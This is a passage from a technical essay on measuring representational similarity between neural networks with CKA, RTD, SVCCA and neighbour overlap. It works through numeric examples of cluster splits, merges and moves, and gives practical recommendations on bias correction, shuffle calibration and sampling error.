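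The split may come largely from dividing by the average error rate. Suppose a network misclassifies 10% of clean images, and each error the distortion adds is also a changed prediction. When the distortion adds 10, 20, 40 and 60 percentage points of error, the normalised disagreement is 0.67, 1.0, 1.33 and 1.5. It rises steeply and then levels off because the average error rate in the denominator also rises. Over steps of ten points from 0 to 60, the correlation between normalised disagreement and the error rate is only 0.92, although each determines the other.

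A score proportional to the added error would therefore have a correlation of 1 with the error rate and 0.92 with disagreement. 1 − CKA comes close, with correlations of 0.94 to 1.00 and 0.85 to 0.93. RTD's curve presumably levels off more, which brings its shape closer to that of disagreement. Both scores rise as the distortion gets stronger, so these correlations mostly measure how well the curves' shapes match and are weak evidence of which score ranks pairs of networks correctly.

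A comparison of two kinds of ensemble (groups of networks) has a similar weakness. The less diverse ensemble had 34% lower disagreement, 32% lower RTD and 65% lower 1 − CKA, and the paper concludes that RTD measures diversity on the same scale as disagreement. But taking the square root of 1 − CKA would shrink its drop to 41% without changing any ranking.

ReSi is a harder test because its networks differ only in their seeds, and the range of disagreement is much narrower. For three language models on two datasets, using the token that feeds the classifier, the rank correlation between CKA and disagreement is 0.50 to 0.58 in four of the six cases and close to zero in the other two. The correlation for RTD never exceeds 0.13. RTD does very well along a training run or a series of distortions, but evidently not at identifying which pairs disagree most among ten similar language models.

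### Matching layers across seeds

Tulchinskii and colleagues repeated Kornblith and colleagues' layer-matching test on ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. RTD and RTD-Lite each found the corresponding layer 98% of the time, and CKA found it 96% of the time. This 2-point gap is smaller than the 3.3-point gap between the two studies' results for CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues had reported as 99.3% accurate.

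CKA and RTD-Lite both do well here despite their poor results on the clusters test, probably because all the networks have the same design and learn the same labels. The networks therefore tend to form the same class clusters and separate them at about the same depth. A score only has to rate the corresponding layer in the other network highest, and that layer has nearly the same clusters in nearly the same arrangement.

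CKA can match corresponding layers of two networks by a wide margin even when the number of clusters changes from layer to layer. Suppose an early layer separates eight classes into two groups, a middle layer into four and a late layer into all eight, with tight, equidistant clusters each time. If both networks do this in the same way, linear CKA is 1 between corresponding layers. By the splitting formula, it is 0.58 between early and middle layers, 0.65 between middle and late, and 0.38 between early and late.

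SVCCA is 1 for all of these comparisons, as it was when the ten clusters split or merged, so it can't distinguish the layers. This may have contributed to its 9.9% accuracy in the earlier test, about what guessing among ten layers would give, although real layers differ in many other ways.

The test becomes harder if networks trained from different seeds don't form the same clusters. CKA would probably do badly, for example, on the very wide and deep networks that Nguyen and colleagues studied, where a different group of images dominated in each training run. A success rate of 96% on ordinary small networks therefore shows that CKA can detect when networks share a cluster structure, but not that it can measure how far apart two different structures are.

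### What a benchmark of cluster changes would need

A better benchmark would use networks with the same design and inputs that learn to group those inputs differently. CIFAR-100 suits this purpose because its 100 classes form 20 broader groups of five, such as fish or flowers. Some networks could learn the 100 classes, some the 20 groups, and some 20 random groups of five classes each. Comparing these networks would separate the effect of changing the number of clusters from the effect of changing their membership.

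For tight, equidistant clusters, the expected scores can be calculated from the formulas. Linear CKA between the 100 classes and either set of 20 groups is √(19/99), or 0.44, since both sets merge whole classes. Between the real and the random groups, it is about 0.19. Scores from real networks may differ greatly from these values because labels alone don't guarantee the intended clusters. For example, a network trained only to recognise fish may still keep sharks and trout apart. Researchers would have to measure the clusters in each layer, on images outside the training set, and discard networks that didn't form the intended ones, much as Klabunde and colleagues discarded groups whose accuracy didn't separate.

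Testing the effect of distances between clusters would need a separate series of models. A term in the training objective could push the class averages apart by different amounts while the labels stay the same. Each setting would need several seeds to compare the effect of the clusters with the ordinary variation between training runs, as in Ding and colleagues' detection test. The series would also need more settings than the two or three groups in most of ReSi's tests, because a score that separates the extremes may not follow the changes in between.

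The expected order has to come from something other than the clusters, or the benchmark would repeat the weakness of the clusters test. The order can come from behaviour, but different behaviours will give different orders. A score that stays the same when the gap between two classes widens could accurately reflect an existing classifier's predictions but not how quickly a new classifier learns.

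## How to compare networks whose clusters may differ

The ranking of a set of networks depends on which behaviour is measured, so nobody can judge a similarity score before deciding what the comparison is for. Most of the remaining work is finding out which inputs and which directions in representation space produce the score.

### 1. Say which differences should count

Two networks may differ in which inputs share a cluster, in the distances between clusters, in the detail inside clusters, or in their outputs. Similarity scores are much more sensitive to some of these differences than to others. Researchers have to choose a score before seeing the results, because otherwise they can often find one that gives the answer they prefer.

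The table's numbers were calculated for ten tight, equal clusters of 100 inputs each. The clusters are equidistant except in rows that mention a circle. Neighbour overlap uses ten neighbours per input. In the row on detail, half the variance is unrelated detail spread over 100 directions. RTD measures difference, so it rises where the other scores fall.

| Change | Linear CKA | RBF CKA | SVCCA | Neighbour overlap | RTD |
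|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters split or merge | Falls by an amount that depends on the gaps (0.69 or 0.99 for a split into twenty) | Same if all gaps are equal; a narrow kernel reacts more to small gaps | Stays at 1 | Falls only if neighbours separate or mix with others | Rises with the gaps that open or close |
| One cluster moves far away | Falls to 0.33 | Stays near 1 if narrow, falls to about 0.34 if wide | Stays at 1 | Stays at 1 | Rises |
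| Two opposite clusters on a circle trade places | Falls to 0.52 | Stays near 1 if narrow, falls if wide | Falls to 0.60 | Stays at 1 | Rises, but only through loops |
| All inputs change clusters at random | Falls to 0.01 | Falls to 0.01 | Falls to 0.08 | Falls to 0.01 | Rises |
| Detail inside clusters changes | Falls only to 0.92 | Depends on the bandwidth | Falls to about 0.33, or to 0.08 with very many inputs | Falls to 0.10 | Rises through many short bars |
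| Rings split or merge | Depends on which points go where | No consistent order at the usual bandwidth | Same order as linear CKA | Falls as neighbours separate | Mostly follows the number of rings |

Cluster membership and outputs matter to someone who wants to keep using an existing classifier, while linear CKA better suits someone who plans to train a new linear readout with limited weights. None of the columns gives the number of clusters, which is simpler to compare by running a clustering method on each network separately.

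### 2. Choose the inputs and report how many classes they span

A CKA value depends on the inputs as well as the two networks. Yamins and Nayebi point out that even a perfect score on a finite sample guarantees similarity only for the sampled representations, unless those inputs determine the representations of all other inputs.

A 2026 contest showed how much the choice of inputs matters. Entrants had to pick 1,000 images on which about 141 vision models would have the lowest average CKA. Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction* describes the winning entry, which used only images of dogs and wild canids and had an average of 0.45, compared with 0.61 for the entry in 72nd place. The models were the same for every entry, so the difference came from the images. The restriction to dogs explains only part of the winning result, because the winners also ran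 a long search among 6,250 candidates for the images that most divided the models. A reader who knows only that two networks scored 0.5 can't tell whether the inputs showed a thousand kinds of object or one. *Dogs aren’t Cars* explains why this matters, which is that categories can dominate the score.

Rankings of network pairs carry over from one dataset to another better than the scores do, but not perfectly. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* compared 64 vision models on 23 datasets. The correlation between the models' pairwise CKA values on two datasets averaged 0.76 and was lower for unusual material such as medical images. One broad dataset and one narrow one therefore support a general claim better than a single large one.

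The same study tested how many images CKA needs by increasing the sample from 1 to 40 images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and measuring how much the scores changed with each increase. Linear CKA scores stabilized at 10 images per class, while RBF CKA with a bandwidth of 0.2 needed 30.

"Ten per class" is easy to misapply because the total depends on the number of classes. It means 10,000 images for 1,000 classes, but only 100 for ten. It also doesn't cover agreement within a class, where even 100 images left a chance level of about 0.50 in the earlier example. A report should give the number of classes, the number of inputs in each, and the total.

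### 3. Look at the variance before trusting one number

The eigenvalues of each covariance matrix show whether a few directions determine the score. The participation ratio, which summarizes the eigenvalues in one number, is 9 for the ten equidistant clusters. It rises to 19 when each cluster splits in two, falls to 4 when the original ten merge in pairs, and approaches 1 as one cluster moves far away.

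The participation ratio separates two changes that both give a linear CKA of 0.69. It is 19 when the ten clusters split into twenty and 4.3 when one of them moves about 1.7 spacings away. But when the ten clusters merge in pairs, the participation ratio is 4 and the CKA is 0.67, so even together the two numbers barely distinguish a merger from a moved cluster.

A table of distances between class averages distinguishes the merger from the move, because five of the distances are zero after the merger and nine are unusually long after the move. A plot of the inputs along the leading principal directions, coloured by class, also helps, mainly because it exposes a small distant group that doesn't coincide with any class. But clusters that overlap in the plot may be well separated. Ten equidistant clusters spread their variance equally over nine directions, and a two-dimensional plot shows only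 two ninths of it.

### 4. Correct the bias and shuffle the pairing

Ordinary CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many dimensions because it includes the diagonal of each Gram matrix, which holds each input's similarity with itself. These entries are positive in both networks even if the networks have nothing in common, so their products always add to the numerator. With enough dimensions, the other entries become negligible next to the diagonal, the two matrices become nearly alike, and CKA approaches 1.

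*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* demonstrated this with random numbers. It compared a table of 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. The bias-corrected score stayed near 0 in every comparison. An approximate formula quoted in the paper puts ordinary CKA at about 0.07 for the narrowest table and 0.71 for the widest, and above 0.99 if both tables had 250,000 columns.

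The correction sets the diagonal to zero and changes the centering to match. If aᵢⱼ is an entry off the diagonal and n the number of inputs, the corrected entry is

aᵢⱼ − (sum of row i + sum of column j)/(n − 2) + (sum of all entries)/((n − 1)(n − 2)).

Bias-corrected CKA is the cosine between two matrices treated this way. It can be negative, and a value around zero means no more agreement than expected by chance.

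The same paper compared two image networks with brain scans of people looking at the same 720 pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher when the scans were paired with the correct pictures than when the pairing was shuffled. The corrected score was about zero for shuffled scans and small but positive for correctly paired scans from early visual areas. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) found that in language models, adding noise to a representation or breaking the pairing raised ordinary CKA but not the corrected score.

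Some bias remains, because CKA has no unbiased estimator, as Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance*. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that one source is the denominator, which the standard correction leaves biased when the recorded units are themselves a sample from a larger population. This matters for brain recordings, but much less for an artificial layer in which a researcher can record every unit.

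Bias correction does not remove the distant cluster's effect on the score. With ten clusters and 1,000 inputs, the chance level of linear CKA is only about 0.01, so correcting for it hardly changes the score of 0.33.

In one case, the correction hides a change in the clusters. When each input moved the same distance in a direction of its own, ordinary CKA fell towards 0.09 as the ten clusters became less compact. The corrected score stayed at exactly 1 because the move adds a constant only to the diagonal of the Gram matrix. This is appropriate if these individual directions are noise, but not if the comparison is meant to show whether the clusters are compact. To detect that change, researchers can report the share of each network's variance that lies between classes, which falls as the clusters loosen.

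#### Calibration by shuffling

A corrected score still needs a test of whether it exceeds chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* sets one out that works for any similarity score:

1. Compute the score for the correctly paired inputs.
2. Shuffle the rows of one representation and compute the score again. Repeat this 200 times or more.
3. Put all 201 scores in order and take the 191st from the bottom as the threshold, which corresponds to a 5% level.
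4. Subtract the threshold from the original score and divide by 1 minus the threshold. Set negative results to 0.

The p-value is the share of the 201 scores (the original and 200 shuffles) that are at least as high as the original, so it can't go below 1/201, or about 0.005. For linear CKA, the shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers on an older graphics card, so computing time is no reason to skip them. Calibrated CKA was close to bias-corrected CKA in simulations, which is reassuring because the two methods work differently.

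If the reported score is the highest over many pairs of layers, the threshold has to come from the highest score after each shuffle, with the same shuffle applied to all layers of a model. On random data, the highest CKA was larger for models with 128 layers than for models with two, and calibrating each pair of layers separately did not remove the difference. Choosing the layer in advance avoids this problem and the disputes over how calibrating a maximum affects trends with model size.

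When the inputs fall into classes, different shuffles test different things. Shuffling all inputs freely tests whether the networks share any structure, including the classes. Shuffling only within classes tests whether they represent individual inputs similarly, beyond sharing the classes. Exchanging whole classes of equal size tests whether they arrange the classes similarly. The two networks that share ten equidistant class averages but no detail pass only the first test. Their CKA stays at about 0.92 when inputs are shuffled within classes. It also stays there when whole classes are exchanged, because exchanging equidistant classes doesn't change the distances between them.

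### 5. Leave out each class, then the most extreme inputs

A low score may come from a difference across the whole representation or only in one group of inputs. Recomputing the score with one class left out at a time, in both networks, helps to tell these cases apart.

If one of ten equidistant clusters has moved very far away in the second network, linear CKA between the two networks is 0.33. Leaving out one of the nine unmoved clusters changes the score only slightly, to 1/√8, or 0.35, by the limit that Davari and colleagues derived. Leaving out the moved cluster raises the score to 1, because the other nine have the same arrangement in both networks, so the low score was due to that one cluster.

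The table adds four other changes, again calculated for equal, tight clusters.

| Change | All ten classes | Without a class that did not move | Without a class that moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| One moves far away | 0.33 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Two move far away, at right angles to each other | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Two move far away together | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Each splits in two, all twenty equidistant | 0.69 | 0.69 for any class | – |
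| They merge in pairs, all five equidistant | 0.67 | 0.69 for any class | – |

When a split or merger affects every class, removing any single class doesn't produce an exceptional score. Removing one class at a time has a weakness when two clusters have moved, as the rows for those cases show. The other moved cluster remains, so the score stays low, and in one case it drops from 0.47 to 0.35. Removing classes cumulatively, starting with the one farthest from the centre in either network, avoids this, and the score reaches 1 once both moved clusters are gone.

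Small groups that cut across classes need a separate check. One can rank the inputs by their distance from the centre in each network, remove the top 1% of both lists from both networks, and recompute the score. One can then repeat this with the top 10%, the share whose removal made the block structure disappear in large image networks. If the score changes a lot, it is better to report it with and without those inputs. They may be the most interesting part of the comparison, so dropping them without saying so would be as misleading as letting them determine the result.

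### 6. Report agreement between and within classes separately

To measure agreement between classes, one can replace each input's representation with the average for its class and compute CKA. To measure agreement within classes, one can subtract the class averages from the original representations and compute CKA on what remains. In the example with a score of 0.92, these two values would be 1 and, after bias correction, about 0. Together they show that the networks agree between classes but not within them, which the single score does not reveal.

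Between-class CKA needs careful interpretation because it compares only the class averages, which are few. If the averages of ten equally sized classes have a participation ratio of 5 in both networks, unrelated arrangements of the classes give an ordinary CKA of 0.56 on average. If the classes are equidistant in both networks, the score is 1 however the classes are paired. A between-class CKA of 0.9 may mean only that both networks keep all ten classes well apart. Recomputing the score after shuffling which class in one network is paired with which in the other shows how much of it does not depend on matching the same classes.

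Within classes, the main problem is having too few images. Pooling the deviations from all classes into one matrix uses the data better than computing a separate score for each class. With ten classes of 100 images and unrelated detail in 100 directions, pooling lowers the chance level from about 0.50 to about 0.10 before any correction. Pooling can hide one class in which the networks agree unusually well, so separate scores are still worth computing for large classes.

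### 7. Add a score of a different kind and a measure of behaviour

A second similarity score is useful only if it can fail independently of the first. RBF CKA with a wide kernel provides almost no information beyond linear CKA, and Procrustes distance has the same limitation when a cluster moves far away. Neighbour overlap and RTD respond to different aspects of the data.

Neighbour overlap is easier to run and interpret than RTD, but the neighbourhood should be smaller than the smallest class of interest. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* found that the score was noisy on small collections of test questions and depended on the number of neighbours, so trying more than one number is worthwhile. RTD or a faster relative is better suited to questions about loops or the distances at which clusters join.

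Comparing CKA with neighbour overlap narrows down how two networks differ. High neighbour overlap with low CKA suggests that the clusters have the same members but are spaced or arranged differently. High CKA with low neighbour overlap suggests that the networks share little beyond coarse classes. If both scores are low, inputs may have changed clusters, and a table of which inputs cluster together in each network would show whether they did.

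None of this shows what the networks do. For classifiers, the natural measure is the share of inputs on which their predictions differ. If the networks have no common output, a researcher can train the same type of simple classifier on each representation and compare the errors. Comparing accuracy alone is a poor substitute, and the relation between accuracy and CKA varies with the dataset. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* found many pairs of models with high accuracy but low CKA on ImageNet. On single-domain datasets, such as flowers, similar accuracy was much more closely associated with high CKA.

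### 8. Do not rank pairs that differ by less than the sampling error

If networks A and B have a CKA of 0.62 and networks A and C have 0.60, another sample of images might reverse the order. A simple check is to draw half the inputs at random, without replacement, a few hundred times and compute both scores on each half. The spread across halves is roughly the standard error for the full set. Both scores come from the same images and share much of their error, so the spread of their difference matters more than the spread of either score. If the order reverses in more than a small share of the halves, the pairs count as tied.

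Drawing with replacement, as in the usual bootstrap, puts copies of some inputs in the sample. These copies are each other's nearest neighbours in both networks, which inflates neighbour overlap and, to a lesser extent, CKA. Drawing images within each class supports a claim about these ten classes, but a claim about classes in general requires drawing whole classes. A claim about training methods requires several networks per method, because adding images doesn't show how much results vary between random seeds.

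There is some theory on how the error shrinks. Xiong and colleagues studied the centered kernel distance, which is the distance between the two centered tables of similarities, where CKA is the cosine of the angle between them. Unlike CKA, its square does have an unbiased estimator. They prove that the variance of this estimator is at most proportional to

D²ε + ε², where ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂.

Here D is the true distance, M is the number of inputs, and N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of units sampled from the two networks. The dimension of the input space doesn't appear, so natural images don't necessarily require far more samples than simple patterns.

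By the same formula, adding inputs barely lowers ε once they far outnumber the units. With 10,000 inputs and 100 units from each network, ε is 0.0201. A hundred times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.0200, while 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units from each network give 0.003. Xiong and colleagues therefore recommend keeping the numbers of inputs and units about equal, and they found that this also gave more accurate rankings in monkey recordings and trained networks. When every unit in an artificial layer is recorded, only the inputs are a sample, so the advice is just to use more inputs.

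The bound does not apply to CKA, and Xiong and colleagues have no comparable result for it. The distance does not solve the problem of moved clusters either, because it has no upper limit and grows with the square of how far a cluster moves away. The constant in the bound depends on the largest fourth moment of the units' responses, so a distant group of inputs also weakens the bound. Xiong and colleagues do not present the distance as a better score, and they advise using several measures together.

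### What a CKA value can carry alone

If bias-corrected CKA is clearly above its shuffled values, the two networks share some structure on the inputs used. If it is very close to 1, their high-variance directions nearly match after a rotation and a change of scale. CKA is useful for some coarse comparisons. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight scores on vision models and found that linear CKA and Procrustes distance were especially good at separating trained from untrained models. CKA also has a good record of matching layers between ordinary networks with the same design.

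An intermediate or low score doesn't show whether clusters split, merged, moved or exchanged members, and it isn't evidence that the networks behave differently. A high score doesn't show that they agree about individual inputs or work in the same way. In an experiment on handwritten digits, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* used an extra training term to change how a network's units were organised. CKA did not change significantly, but different parts of the input drove the altered networks' outputs, and how well they performed on unfamiliar data also changed.

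The size of a difference between two CKA values also has no fixed meaning. For the ten clusters, a fall from 0.69 to 0.62 could mean either that one cluster moved from 1.7 to 2 spacings away, or that the clusters had already split into twenty and the variance between the halves grew by a fifth.
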